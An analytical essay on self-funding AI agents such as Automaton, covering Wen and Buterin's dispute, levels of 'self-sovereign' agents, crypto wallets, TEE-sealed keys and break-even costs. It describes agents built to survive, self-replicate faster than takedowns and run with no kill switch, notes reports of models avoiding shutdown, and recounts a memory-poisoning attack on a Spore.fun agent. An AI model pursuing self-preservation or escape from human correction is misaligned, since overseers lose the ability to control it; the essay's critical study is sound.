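# AI agents that earn money, change themselves and start new instances: tools or agents?

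## What a self-funding AI agent is and what the dispute is about

A self-funding AI agent is a computer program that uses artificial intelligence to earn money and pays its running costs from its earnings. Today, nearly every AI system runs on computers that a person or company pays for, and it stops when the payments stop. Some developers are trying to end this dependence by designing programs that hold money, rent their own computers and, in the more ambitious versions, pay for new copies of themselves. In *Self-Sovereign Agent*, Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) concede that nobody has yet built a program that does all of this without people, but they consider it a near-term possibility. Their paper raises the same question as a public quarrel in February 2026 between Sigil Wen, a young developer, and Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, which is whether a program that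 pays its own running costs is still a tool.

The core of such a program is a language model, which is software trained on large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives. ChatGPT and Claude are familiar examples. A language model alone only produces text. An agent program runs a language model in a loop. In each round, the program gives the model a description of the situation, the model writes an action, and the program carries it out through a tool such as a web browser or a command line. The result goes into the next round. One running copy of an agent program is called an instance, and it has its own memory and usually its own money.

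That money sits on a blockchain, a record of payments that many computers keep in common, so that no single bank or company can rewrite it. Anyone spending from a blockchain account must sign each payment with the account's private key, a long secret number. A wallet is software that holds the key and signs the payments. The computers that keep the record check the signature but don't require a name or passport, so an agent program can control an account there even though no bank would open one for it. For everyday costs, these designs mostly use stablecoins, blockchain tokens whose issuers try to keep them at a fixed price, usually one US dollar.

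### Three meanings of "agent"

Computer scientists call a program an agent when it acts in the kind of loop just described. Lawyers and economists use the word for someone who acts on behalf of another party (the principal), as an estate agent does when selling a house for its owner. Philosophers usually mean a being that acts for its own goals. People are agents in that sense and, on many accounts, so are at least some animals.

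A tool is something that serves ends set by someone else, who remains answerable for its use. A tool can also be a program in a loop and, at least in the everyday sense, a representative. For example, a program that trades shares for an investor reads prices, picks trades and carries them out around the clock with the investor's money. It is a tool because the investor chose its end, which is profit, and has to answer for it if the program breaks the rules of the exchange.

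Now suppose the investor lets the program keep its profits in its own wallet and pay its own server bills, and then loses interest. The loop runs as before, but the program no longer represents anyone in particular. The dispute is about whether it now acts for ends of its own or is merely a tool that somebody left switched on.

An agent that acts "on its own" can be acting unaided or for its own sake, and the wording of the debate tends to hide the difference. Wen's essay, in a passage quoted in CryptoRank's *‘This is wrong,’ Vitalik Buterin slams Web4 vision of superintelligent AI*, divides future AI agents into those "acting on behalf of a human" and those "acting entirely on their own (automatons)". But a dishwasher also runs on its own in the first sense. Qu and colleagues similarly blur the two senses when they write that a self-funding agent deals with markets "on its own behalf", because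 the reason they give is that it may carry on after its operator loses interest or disappears. This is a good reason to think that the program needs nobody to keep it running, but what it would be running for is a separate question.

### Automaton, from first start to first child

Wen announced on 17 February 2026 that he had created the first AI to earn the money it needs to run, improve itself and make copies of itself "without a human", as Christopher (2026) reported in *Autonomy vs. Guardrails*. His project, Conway Research, published the code under the name Automaton. Conway Research's *Automaton*, the guide that comes with the code, explains the design step by step. It describes what the builders intend the program to do and contains no test results.

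A person starts the first automaton by downloading the code and running it. A setup routine generates an Ethereum wallet, then signs a message with it to obtain an API key, a kind of password that lets one program use another's services. This doesn't require an account in a human's name. The person also has to enter a name, the creator's blockchain address and what Conway Research calls the genesis prompt, an initial instruction in ordinary text that tells the automaton what to do. The routine saves these settings and starts the loop. According to Conway Research, the automaton operates autonomously from then on.

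On each turn, the language model receives the automaton's identity, its credit balance, its survival tier (explained below) and the history so far. It reasons about what to do, calls a tool and reads the result. The tools give it a Linux computer with a command line, files, internet domains, further calls to language models, and blockchain payments. Between turns, a background process called the heartbeat checks the program's health and balance, even while the main loop sleeps. The automaton also keeps a file called SOUL.md, which it revises over time. Conway Research describes this file as the automaton "writing who it is becoming", which is a grand phrase for a language model editing a text file about the instance it runs in.

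The credit balance determines which of four survival tiers the automaton is in. In the "normal" tier, it uses a leading model and a fast heartbeat. In "low_compute", it switches to a cheaper model, slows the heartbeat and drops non-essential tasks. In "critical", it makes as few model calls as possible and looks for any way to earn money. When the balance reaches zero, it enters the "dead" tier and stops.

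Christopher concludes that the goal of the design is survival rather than completing tasks, and finds this somewhat worrying, given how far models reportedly go to avoid being turned off. Stopping when the money runs out is only a constraint and doesn't imply a desire for money. A prepaid phone also stops at zero balance. But Automaton includes the balance and the tier in the text that the model reads on every turn, so an aim of staying solvent can shape what it does next. Conway Research wrote that aim in, however, so its effect on the automaton's behaviour doesn't settle whose aim it is.

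While it runs, an automaton can edit its own source code, install tools, change its heartbeat schedule and write new skills. A log records every change, a version history keeps the earlier states, rate limits slow the editing, and the automaton cannot edit certain protected files. It edits only the software around the language model. It rents the model itself by the call, and the models available at launch included Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 and Kimi K2.5.

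An automaton with money to spare can create a child. It rents a new computer, moves funds into the child's wallet, writes a genesis prompt and lets the child run. The child must then keep its own balance above zero. Parent and child can exchange messages, and the software records which automaton created which. Cookie (2026) relays Wen's essay at length in *Web 4.0, perhaps the narrative most needed by cryptocurrency*. In that essay, part of a child's earnings goes back to its parent, and each generation then funds the next.

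A human wrote the parent agent's seed instruction, but the parent itself writes the seed instruction for any child it starts. The human's words still influence the child's instruction through the parent, but nobody has to read or approve the new version. Wu Shuo Blockchain's *Web4 Outlook* (2026) attributes to Wen the idea that an automaton's creator might be another agent or someone who has since disappeared.

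Three written laws are meant to constrain the lineage (an instance and all its descendants). Every child receives them, and the protected files prevent them from being edited out. The first law forbids harm to humans, including financial harm, tells the automaton not to act when in doubt, and overrides every other objective, including survival. The second tells it to earn its living through honest work that others pay for voluntarily, and to die rather than break the first law. The third forbids deception and gives the creator full audit rights, but also tells the automaton that it owes strangers no obedience and should guard its reasoning and prompt against manipulation.

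File protection fixes the wording of these laws but doesn't ensure that a language model follows them. An automaton in the "critical" tier is supposed to look for any path to revenue, but the second law allows only honest ones. Wen has also mentioned prediction markets as a place where automatons compete for income, according to TBPN Digest's *Sigil Wen's Web 4.0* (2026), a summary of an interview with him. On such a market people bet on future events, and one trader's gain is another's loss, which seems to conflict with the ban on financial harm. Presumably this is allowed because the loser agreed to the bet, but that is not explicit in the laws.

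Conway Research advertises Automaton as needing no human operator, but someone has to run the code, write the first prompt and put in the first money. The creator's command-line program also includes a command for adding funds. TBPN Digest reports that Wen told his interviewers he loaded server credits $1,000 at a time, that the agents used them up within minutes, and that he had run his personal credit cards to their limit. So at the start of 2026, the best-known self-funding agents were receiving money from Wen, their inventor. He declined to say which ways of earning had worked.

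### Wen's case: permission is the bottleneck

Wen argues for building all this because, as Conway Research puts it, "the most intelligent system ever built cannot buy a $5 server". Models can write software that people pay for, but a human still has to create the account, enter the card number and approve the purchase. Wen's essay gives the examples of ChatGPT, which does nothing until a user prompts it, Claude Code, which cannot deploy code without its user's authorisation, and OpenClaw, a popular open-source agent program that cannot buy itself a server or a domain. He concludes that the bottleneck has moved from intelligence to permission, a point reported in French in Cryptoast's *Un agent IA autonome qui « finance sa propre existence » avec x402 ?*. In his view, the internet is built on the assumption that its users are human, and this keeps AI from acting in the world.

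Wen's remedy is Conway, which gives an agent program a wallet, rented Linux servers, access to leading models and a way to register domains. It takes payment in stablecoins without asking who the customer is. The payments use x402, a protocol from the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. A server answers a request with a bill, the agent program repeats the request with a signed payment attached, and the server checks the payment and delivers what was requested. Wen also argues that as models get cheaper, the cost of keeping an agent running falls towards zero, so agents that pay for themselves will come to outnumber human users by orders of magnitude.

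Christopher points out that none of the parts was new. The payment protocol and wallets for agents already existed, and OpenClaw had made the heartbeat common. Conway combined them under the rule that the agent must earn enough to keep running. Only its sale of computing to unidentified programs went further, and Christopher noted in February that nobody had verified whether Conway could deliver this on any real scale.

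If permission were the main obstacle, agent programs that have it should be able to support themselves. Some doubt that they can. According to Wu Shuo Blockchain, Denis Romanovskiy, chief AI officer of the software company Softswiss, granted that agents can do some paid tasks but thought that weaknesses in planning, memory and tool use still limit both unsupervised work and economic autonomy. Qu and colleagues, who take the prospect of independent agents more seriously than most, also list reliability over long tasks among the unsolved problems. Small early mistakes build up because the model keeps working from its own earlier output.

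With Conway, Wen has removed the requirement that a person approve each purchase. The program still depends on sellers' permission, since a company that sells servers without asking for a name can decide to stop. Wen treats the approval requirement as a leftover from an internet designed for people, but it is also one of the ways a person finds out what the program is doing.

### Buterin's two objections

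Buterin answered Wen on X on 19 February 2026. His post, as reproduced in ForkLog's *Buterin Criticizes Autonomous AI and Reveals Details of Major Ethereum Updates* (2026), opens "Bro, this is wrong" and objects to "lengthening the feedback distance between humans and AIs". By feedback distance he seems to mean how much a program does, and for how long, before a person sees the result and can correct it. He argues that a longer distance leads today to "slop", output that solves no useful problem for anyone, and that once AI is powerful enough to be dangerous, it maximises "the risk of an irreversible anti-human outcome". COAI Research's *Position* similarly discusses Automaton as a case of gradual disempowerment, the slow loss of human influence as AI systems take over more of the economy.

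Buterin had expressed this view before. CryptoRank's *Vitalik Buterin Slams Agentic AI Models, Prefers Open-Weight AI Models Instead* quotes an earlier post in which he complained that developers were making AI as "agentic" as possible when more openings for human input would produce better results. In January 2025 he had contrasted AI as "independent self-replicating intelligent life", which he called AI done wrong, with AI as "mecha suits for the human mind". A mecha suit is a giant robot that a person wears and steers, and Buterin thinks AI should likewise remain a tool.

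Wen's side can reply that the creator of an automaton has full audit rights, so the distance need not be great for a creator who reads the logs. But creators don't have to read them, and with a child it is unclear whether "the creator" is a person or the parent program. One could also argue that payment is feedback, since an automaton that produces nothing anyone wants will run out of money. This argument is stronger than it may look, but it depends on who is paying and for what. Conway Research counts other agents among the customers, and people pay for plenty of things that Buterin would call slop. Wen's own defence, as TBPN Digest summarises it, is that such systems are safer if developers build them openly, where a community can watch, than if they build them in private. That would help outsiders study automatons, but it would do less to help anybody correct a particular one.

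Buterin also objects to the word "sovereign". The language models behind Automaton come largely from OpenAI and Anthropic, so the supposedly independent agent depends on two large companies, even if it owns a wallet. Calling this sovereignty, he wrote in a line quoted by CryptoRank, supposes that "centralized trust assumptions can be put in a corner and ignored", the attitude that Ethereum exists to fight. EtherWorld's *Vitalik Pushes Back on “Sovereign AI” as Web4 Essay Sparks Debate* describes the same problem in terms of layers, with payments that may be decentralised and intelligence that is not.

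Soon afterwards, in June 2026, Anthropic disabled two new models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for every customer to comply with a national-security order from the US government. Blockchain Commons took this as proof that a government can switch off a leading model overnight, and Gomez (2026), in *Cohere CEO on G7 leaders’ choice*, used it to argue for national control of AI. Both have an interest in the matter, since Blockchain Commons promotes what it calls self-sovereign computing and Gomez runs a competitor of Anthropic. But the episode does support Buterin on the narrow point: any agent program that depended on those two models would have lost them that day. It would probably have survived, because Anthropic's other models kept running and an automaton can change models. It could also use a model such as Kimi K2.5, whose developer has published its weights (the numbers that make up a trained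 model). No model company could then cut it off, but whoever rents it the computer still could.

To meet Buterin's objection about large companies, a developer would move the agent to open models on scattered computers, but that would put it further from human correction, which is his other objection. He can hold both because his concern is with people. "The point of ethereum is to set us free," he wrote, as EtherWorld reports, and he stressed that it was not to release something else that operates freely while people are no better off. On that view, an agent that answers to no one is bad, and so, for a different reason, is one that quietly answers to two companies while its promoters call it free.

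Nader Dabit, who is well known among blockchain developers, disagreed with him. Dabit replied that most progress in cryptocurrency came from people who shipped something strange before anyone saw its use. Christopher settled on a middle position, favouring more such experiments but in controlled settings.

### What "self-sovereign" would require

Wen and Buterin argue about sovereignty without defining it. Qu and colleagues, computer scientists at the National University of Singapore and at Berkeley, do define it. A self-sovereign agent, in their sense, is a persistent AI system that sustains its own operation by acquiring and allocating resources, and that plans and acts through digital interfaces without continuing human participation. It has four properties:

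- **Operational independence:** it performs tasks without a human overseeing it in real time.
- **Resource autonomy:** it acquires, manages and spends enough money or computing credit to keep going without a fixed human sponsor.
- **Persistence:** it can move, copy or restart itself on different computers, so that no single party can easily shut it down.
- **Adaptive capability:** it can change its behaviour, strategies or tools to keep performing as conditions change.

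They treat this as the far end of a scale with four levels.

| Level | What the agent program can do | What can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Tool-assisted | Carry out tasks of many steps with accounts, computing and money from a sponsor | The sponsor, by ending the process or revoking its credentials |
| 2. Economically self-sustained | Hold and spend its own funds, and expect to cover its costs | The one host or account provider on which it depends, whatever its balance |
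| 3. Replication-persistent | Rent new computers and pass on its keys, policies and memory to new instances | Takedowns that come faster than new instances |
| 4. Fully self-sovereign | Propose, test and install changes to its own strategies, tools and code | No single party |

Levels 2 and 3 each have a threshold that can be written as an inequality. An agent program reaches level 2 when E[R] ≥ C, where E[R] is its expected revenue over some period, say a week, and C is everything it spends in that period: model calls, outside tools, servers and storage, transaction fees, and money wasted on failed attempts. Level 3 becomes practical when λ_spawn > λ_takedown, meaning that new working instances appear faster than hosts, providers or authorities stop existing ones. The two conditions are independent, because a profitable agent on a single server is still easy to stop, and a lineage that copies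 itself quickly at a loss will still run out of money.

Automaton has features from every level, since it has a wallet, child instances and the ability to edit itself, but it may not meet the levels' thresholds. It is at level 2 only if its income covers its costs. If parent and child both rent from Conway Cloud, as the design specifies, one company can stop them both, which is the weakness level 3 is supposed to remove. Qu and colleagues describe earlier systems, such as Truth Terminal, a chatbot with a social-media account and a cryptocurrency wallet, as partial cases too.

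All four properties concern how a system operates, not its purpose. The paper discusses goals only near the end, where it considers only agents that pursue high-level objectives set by the developer, such as long-term survival or steady revenue, and do not rewrite them. Such an agent may change how it earns money, but not the objective of earning it. This restriction is meant to keep the analysis of risk tractable, and the paper says that agents which alter their own top-level goals would pose problems that researchers understand poorly. It also assumes that language models lack self-consciousness and continue to follow instructions. So even a level 4 system, which no one can easily stop and no one needs to fund, pursues a goal that someone else set.

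This is hard to reconcile with their statement that such an agent no longer merely executes its user's intent, and with their description of a shift from controllable tool to digital actor. The level 4 system meets one part of the definition of a tool, because it still serves an end that somebody else set. It may not meet the other part, which is that somebody remains answerable for it, because the developer has left, can no longer change the program, or cannot be found. A sea mine that has broken its mooring is in much the same position. It does what its makers built it to do, but nobody is in charge of it. It is no longer anyone's tool, but it has not acquired ends of its own. To show that a self-funding agent is more than this, one would need some reason, apart from its independence, to count the goal it pursues as its own.

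## How an AI agent holds an identity and a wallet

A self-funding agent is only as independent as its money, and whoever has the private key can spend that money.

### One payment, from key to settlement

When an agent program sets up a wallet on Ethereum or a similar blockchain, the wallet software picks a private key, which is a random whole number *k* between 1 and roughly 2²⁵⁶. The software multiplies a fixed point *G* on a particular curve by *k* to get the public key, *K* = *k*·*G*. A computer does this in a fraction of a second, but nobody knows a practical way to work back from *K* to *k*. The software then runs *K* through a hash function, which turns any input into a short string that nobody can feasibly reverse, and keeps the last 20 bytes as the account's address. According to *Toward Web 4.0* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026), accounts controlled by a single private key, like this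 one, have been the dominant type on Ethereum since it began in 2015.

Suppose the program now needs a table of share prices that a data company sells for one cent. It requests the table over the web. The company's server replies with the status code 402, "Payment Required", and machine-readable instructions that give the price, the stablecoin it accepts and the address to pay. Either the language model or a spending rule that the developer wrote approves the purchase. The wallet then writes a message *m* containing the payer, the recipient, the amount, an expiry time and a one-time number, and computes a signature from *m* and *k*. The program repeats its request with the message and the signature attached.

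The server, or a payment service working for it, forwards both to the blockchain. The computers that keep the record use *m* and the signature to calculate the signer's public key, hash it, and check that the result is the payer's address. They also check that the account holds at least one cent and that the one-time number is new, so that the server cannot collect twice. Then they transfer the cent and the server sends the prices, all without the private key leaving the wallet.

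*Autonomous Agents on Blockchains* (Algithami, 2026) calls such a key a bearer asset because possession alone gives control, as with a banknote. Payments are also final, so no bank can reverse the transfer if the model misreads the price or someone tricks it into paying the wrong address.

### What an x402 payment proves

This exchange of bill and signed payment is x402, the Coinbase protocol that Wen's Conway uses. It is named after code 402 in HTTP, the rules by which browsers and servers exchange data. The code was included early on for browsers that would pay as they went. Allen, Anchuri and colleagues (2026), in *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, explain that such small payments never caught on because people found it tiring to decide whether each page was worth a few cents, and the web came to rely on advertising instead. They think agents may finally make tiny payments common, because software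 can make these decisions quickly within limits that its user sets once. In early 2026, however, x402 had only early adopters and no formal standard, according to Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*.

A settled x402 payment proves that someone or something with access to *k* approved this amount for this recipient. A person, a ten-line script and an agent program running a leading model would all produce the same kind of signature, so the seller cannot tell from it which one is paying. The payment also does not prove that the buyer got what it paid for, since the server could take the cent and send nonsense. On Virtuals, a platform for AI agents with their own tokens, agents reportedly paid one another over $3 million without any escrow (a third party that holds the money until delivery) or any check of the work. The figure comes from people proposing an escrow standard, and Mao and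 colleagues caution that it is unaudited.

### ERC-8004, a register of agents

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) proposes three public registries on a blockchain that a buyer can check to learn more about a seller. The Identity Registry gives each agent a number and points to a file that describes what the agent offers and how to reach it. The Reputation Registry holds ratings from customers, and the Validation Registry holds the results of independent checks, for example by someone who reruns a job and compares the results. The standard does not cover payments, but a customer can attach proof of an x402 payment to a rating.

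The later text, Ethereum's *ERC-8004*, makes each identity a transferable token of the same type that people use to trade digital art. Each identity therefore has an owner, which may be a person, a company or an agent program with its own key. It also lists a payment address, which the owner can change only with a signature from the new address. The signature proves that whoever controls the new address agreed to the change, but not that an AI controls it.

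The register contains even less information about which AI it would be. In the public discussion of *ERC-8004*, an AI developer objected that the registered identity leaves out the language model, although agents can behave very differently depending on which model they run. Ratings are tied to the agent's number, so an owner could also sell the token with its good reputation, and the buyer could run something else under the same number.

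To study how people use the register, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, collected every entry on three blockchains (Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base) from the launch in early 2026 until 13 May. More than 170,000 agents were on the register by then, but most entries were placeholders. Only 3% on Ethereum, 4% on BNB Smart Chain and 15% on Base had a valid file with at least one service address. On Ethereum, 1% of the owners' wallets held 58.5% of the agents, and a single transaction could register as many as 182 agents.

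The ratings were no better. The standard forbids owners from rating their own agents, but an owner can quickly create a new address and use it to do so. The median cost of a rating was about five and a half cents on Ethereum and less than half a cent on BNB Smart Chain and Base. Xiong and colleagues flagged between 59% and 91% of reviewers, depending on the blockchain, as coordinated fake accounts. Without those accounts' ratings, 78% of the rated agents on BNB Smart Chain, 87% on Base and 16% on Ethereum had no valid rating left. The Validation Registry, which might have fixed some of these problems, was not yet running on any of the three blockchains.

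So a customer can rely on the register for little more than confirmation that an entry's current owner got it from the previous one. That may help the customer find an agent again, but it is a weak form of identity.

### Who can sign and who can switch off

Neither x402 nor ERC-8004 shows who else can use the agent's key. That depends on how the developer stores it. The most elaborate method uses a trusted execution environment (TEE), a sealed-off part of a processor designed so that even the machine's owner can't read or change its contents.

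| Arrangement | Who can move the money | Who can stop the program |
|---|---|---|
| The operator can read the key | The program, the operator and anyone who copies the key | The operator and the host |
| A company holds the key | The company, normally on instructions from the program or its operator | The operator and the host; the company can only stop the spending |
| Several parties must sign | Any group large enough under the account's rule | The operator and the host; the signers can only stop the spending |
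| The key is sealed in a TEE | The code inside the TEE, and whoever can replace that code | The owner of the machine, and whoever can replace the code |

The simplest arrangement is to keep the wallet's key in a file on a computer that the operator controls. This is presumably what happens when someone runs Automaton's setup routine on their own machine. The program can make payments without asking anyone, but the operator, or a thief who gets into the computer, can empty the account at any time.

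If a company holds the key, the program asks the company to sign each payment. The operator may never see the key but can usually instruct the company, because the account is in the operator's name. The company can set limits, refuse a payment or close the account, so a self-funding agent still needs much of the permission that Wen wanted to get rid of.

An account can also require signatures from any *t* out of *n* keys. A smart contract, which is a program stored on the blockchain, can check the signatures before it moves money. According to measurements that Xia and colleagues cite, setting up even a simple smart-contract account uses about 18 times as much of the network's computing as a plain payment. Alternatively, the parties can hold shares of one key and compute the signature jointly. Algithami describes this as a protection against the theft of a single key.

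Control of a shared wallet depends on who holds the keys and how many must sign. If the agent and two people hold one key each and any two keys are enough, the agent needs one person's consent to spend, but the two people can take all the money without the agent. If the agent and one person hold the only two keys and both must sign, each can block any payment. In either case, if no person will sign, the agent can't pay its bills, though it will keep running until the server's owner notices the missed payments and shuts it down.

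With a TEE, the program generates its key inside the sealed area, and the key never leaves it. *Trustless Autonomy* (Hu, Liu and Rong, 2025) explains that the machine's administrator and even its operating system can then neither inspect the program nor tamper with it. The TEE can also produce an attestation, a signed statement that includes a hash of the code it is running. *The Agent Economy* (2026), a proposal for an economy of independent agents, claims that such an attestation proves that the TEE is genuine, that it is running the expected code and that secrets such as private keys have not leaked.

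Allen and colleagues are more cautious, noting that people still have to trust the manufacturer to have built the hardware as promised and not to have kept a copy of its private key, and that attackers may find a way into the hardware. A customer also learns little from a hash if the code behind it is secret, because the hash proves only that some program ran correctly.

Sealing the key also does not determine who may replace the code. An operator with that right can install a new version that sends all the money to the operator's own account. A developer at a decentralised cloud provider told Hu and colleagues that his system can put updates under the control of one key, several signers or the vote of an organisation run on a blockchain. If one key controls updates, its holder also controls the money. The owner of the TEE hardware can also unplug it, and if it held the only copy of the agent's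 key, nobody can spend the money again.

### Truth Terminal, the "AI millionaire"

In 2024, a chatbot on X called Truth Terminal acquired a fortune in cryptocurrency, and some people consider it the first AI millionaire. According to the Collective Intelligence Project's *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, its developer, Andy Ayrey, made it by further training an open-source Llama model through conversations with a modified version of Claude Opus. He gave it what the Project calls limited autonomy to post. It posted provocative and absurd material and often wrote about "memetic fitness", the ability of ideas to spread.

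People sent the bot money because they found this entertaining. According to Hu and colleagues, the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen sent $50,000 in bitcoin after the bot asked for it. In October 2024, fans launched a token called Goatseus Maximus (GOAT) in response to the bot's posts, and supporters donated cryptocurrency to it. The bot did not create GOAT, and it did not have to do anything to receive tokens, since anyone can send them to any address. Hu and colleagues put GOAT's peak value at $1 billion, which is the price of one token multiplied by all the tokens in existence. Most of those tokens belonged to other people, and the bot's own holdings were worth millions.

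Ayrey also said that the bot had created a website for GOAT and co-registered its domain name. The bot had done neither, as Protos reported in *Crypto’s most popular AI ‘bot’ Truth Terminal can’t launch its own website*.

Hu and colleagues introduce Truth Terminal as a chatbot that independently manages its X account and its own wallet. But later in the paper they report that Ayrey considered setting up a charitable trust to hold the bot's assets, with a board of trustees to guide its development. He could hardly have planned this unless he, or somebody working with him, could move the assets. Being able to move them is the same, or nearly the same, as being able to read the wallet's key. Ayrey also chose the model, trained it and decided how freely it could post.

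According to Hu and colleagues, supporters trust such agents because nobody can manipulate them without a human operator. Truth Terminal, however, had a human operator. The public could watch the wallet's transactions on the blockchain, but that record shows only that someone used the key, and people seem to have assumed it was the agent.

### Automation is not autonomy

A survey by Allen and colleagues, dated August 2026, includes among popular misconceptions the claim that a wallet makes an AI agent autonomous because the agent can then earn, spend and "survive" on its own. Allen and colleagues belong to or work with the Initiative for CryptoCurrencies and Contracts (IC3), a research group with members at several universities. Their scepticism about wallets is somewhat more telling because they are not hostile to cryptocurrency. Industry partners support IC3, and one of the survey's two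 editors is also chief scientist at Chainlink Labs, a blockchain company.

AI researchers and people who work on blockchains use the word "autonomous" differently. In AI research, an autonomous system acts on its own perception, learning and experience and does not strictly follow rules that somebody programmed in advance. The survey calls this intelligence autonomy. People who work on blockchains call a smart contract autonomous when no one can tamper with it, censor it or shut it down. The survey calls this execution autonomy, and even a thermostat, which has no intelligence autonomy, would have it if nobody could switch it off. Most of today's AI agents have intelligence autonomy but not execution autonomy.

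The survey argues that giving a language model a wallet's private key doesn't make it more intelligent, and that an administrator can still shut down its server as easily as before. The wallet does let the program pay and trade without a person approving each step, but this automation doesn't require a blockchain, because AI agents already use ordinary financial services through software. The survey grants that blockchain payments can be more neutral, in that the network treats an AI's transactions the same as a person's.

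The claim about intelligence autonomy seems clearly right. Automaton does switch to a stronger model when its balance is high, but the improvement comes from paying for a better model, and a sponsor could pay for the same one.

The argument about execution autonomy needs a small correction, because a wallet can help remove one way to stop a program, which is to stop paying its bills. The operator loses this option if the program has an income and the operator cannot get at the money. That isn't the case for Automaton's creator-run version or Truth Terminal, where someone else could presumably empty the wallet. Even an operator who can't get the wallet's key can still shut the program down if it runs on the operator's computer. For real execution autonomy, the program would have to run somewhere else.

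### Sealed keys on other people's computers

In decentralised computing networks, many owners rent out their machines for cryptocurrency, and no single company decides who may be a customer. Phala offers such a network with trusted execution environments (TEEs). Venice.ai sells the use of open models for cryptocurrency without asking customers to open an account. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* (2026), which explores agents meant to outlive the people they act for, concludes that an agent can already buy its own model calls. It also argues that such an agent is impossible to override, and that this impossibility comes from "the infrastructure itself rather than from any custodian's forbearance".

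Hu and colleagues make a similar argument. They distinguish autonomy, where a higher power may still take control of the agent, from sovereignty, where none can. They say sovereignty comes from tamper-resistant infrastructure that anyone can use without permission. The agent can run indefinitely as long as it can pay for its computing in cryptocurrency, and by default it has no kill switch.

This challenges the IC3 survey less than it may seem to. The survey denies that a *wallet* gives execution autonomy, while Hu and colleagues attribute that autonomy to the computers. The survey also warns that combining agents with decentralised systems could produce "unstoppable autonomous agents". Both sources could therefore accept that, to run without anyone's consent, an agent would need a wallet to pay its bills and infrastructure that stops people from interfering. If they disagree, it is about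 how much of this exists today.

The best evidence on that point comes from Hu and colleagues' interviews with thirteen people who had experience of building or deploying such agents, and who had little reason to play down what they had made. One developer said that his agent ran entirely in a TEE and that he had no access to its email or X account. X can still suspend an account whose password is in a TEE. Another developer, at a studio for blockchain games, said that most of today's agents would collapse if someone cut off their data or their access to outside services. A manager in decentralised finance pointed out that neither the models nor the logic connecting them is on a blockchain, and that the agents interact on ordinary centralised platforms.

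Buterin's point about the model companies also applies to sealed agents. If only the wallet and the loop are in the TEE, the company that runs the model can still refuse to answer or, in principle, alter the model's answers. To prevent this, the model has to run in a TEE as well, which some recent Nvidia chips allow. But the operator then cannot use leading models whose developers keep the weights private.

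Spore.fun, an experiment in which agents issue tokens, compete and breed new agents, is a good test because its agents do run in TEEs. *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* cites it as a live case of agents that no human can intervene to stop. But a developer who worked on Spore.fun told Hu and colleagues that his team had added a kill switch, which makes the TEE server stop running an agent if the market value of its token falls for two weeks. The shutdown is automatic, but the team chose the rule that triggers it.

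Not every sealed agent will have such a rule, and an interviewee at another cloud provider said that it is very difficult to have a kill switch inside a TEE unless someone builds it in. He also thought it hard to prove that an agent won't start up again elsewhere. It seems that developers can now build agents with a good deal of execution autonomy, but that other people still have several ways to shut down most of the agents developers call sovereign.

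None of this improves an agent's judgement. Hu and colleagues note that these agents run on fixed models that do not change with experience, so a bad outcome only becomes another entry in memory. Outsiders can also write to that memory. In the Spore.fun experiment, adversaries filled an agent's X feed with posts about "Betty's token" until the agent believed that it owned the token. An agent that bases its spending on what it reads can lose its money this way even if its key is safe. A TEE that keeps the developer out does not stop strangers from planting a false memory, and it would prevent him from correcting one by hand.

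## Whether agents earn enough to cover their costs

An agent program with its own wallet still stops when the wallet is empty, unless somebody refills it. To do without refills, it has to meet the break-even condition of Qu and colleagues, which in full is:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

E[R], the expected revenue, is the average revenue over all the ways a week might go, weighted by how likely each is. The costs are, in order, running the language model (inference), outside software and data, rented computers and storage, blockchain fees, and failures, such as the model calls used for a report that the customer rejects. The categories overlap a little, because a call to a rented model could count as inference or as an outside tool, but this doesn't affect the total as long as each dollar is counted once.

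The condition leaves out the money that started the agent and the time people spend on it. Leaving out the starting money is reasonable if the question is whether the agent can keep going, but leaving out people's time is riskier. An agent that earns $30 a day and spends $20 isn't really covering its costs if its developer has to repair it every evening without pay.

### An example with invented figures

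Suppose an agent program attempts five freelance jobs a day. Each job pays $200 if the client accepts the result and nothing otherwise. The server costs $3 a day, and each attempt costs $4 in model calls, tools and fees, so the agent spends 5 × $4 + $3 = $23 a day. If clients accept a share *p* of the attempts, the agent's average daily income is 5 × $200 × *p*, or $1,000 × *p*. It breaks even when *p* = 23/1,000, which is 2.3%. If each attempt costs $10 instead, the agent spends $53 a day and needs an acceptance rate of 5.3% to break even.

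| Success rate | Failures per accepted job | Average daily result at $4 per attempt | Average daily result at $10 per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 39 | +$2 | −$28 |
| 10% | 9 | +$77 | +$47 |
| 50% | 1 | +$477 | +$447 |

These thresholds are low because a language model's attempt at a job costs so much less than a person would charge. But an agent can meet the condition and still go broke. At a success rate of 2.5% and $4 per attempt, it waits eight days on average for an accepted job and has about a one-in-six chance of getting none in two weeks, during which it spends $322. Qu and colleagues therefore expect a self-funding agent to keep reserves against bad luck, and somebody has to provide those reserves at the start.

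The larger problem is that, at a 2.3% success rate, clients receive more than 40 unusable results for every good one. If each result takes 15 minutes to check and the person checking costs $40 an hour, the client spends over $400 on checking for a job worth $200. Most clients would give up after one or two failures and leave a bad review, and the agent would soon have trouble finding five jobs a day. The number of jobs therefore depends on the success rate, and in practice an agent needs a rate that clients will tolerate, which is probably much closer to 90% than to 2%.

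An agent with a low success rate can still satisfy clients if it can check its own work cheaply. Some programming jobs come with automatic tests, so the agent can try forty times and deliver only the version that passes. The client never learns about the failures. No such test exists for an architect's drawing or an animated film. An agent that can't check its work can cover its costs with a very low success rate only if its failures fall on people who never agreed to be its clients, which is roughly how email spam works.

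### Freelance jobs, blog posts and shops

The Remote Labor Index, published by Mazeika and colleagues in 2025, is the best-known test of agents on paid work. It gave agents projects from the freelance marketplace Upwork, including 3D animation, game development and architectural design, and human evaluators judged whether a client would accept the results. Even Manus, a leading agent program at the time, succeeded on only 2.5% of the projects. In the invented example, an agent with that success rate would just cover its costs at $4 per attempt, but at $10 it would need more than twice that rate to break even.

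Developers have released much stronger models since then, so the 2025 score is a poor guide to what agents can do now. The index also covers complete projects, many of them visual, and Qu and colleagues point out that agents do much better on narrower tasks such as writing code. But even a higher score wouldn't show whether agents can cover their costs, because it doesn't include the cost of each attempt. Qu and colleagues complain that no comprehensive test measures revenue and cost together.

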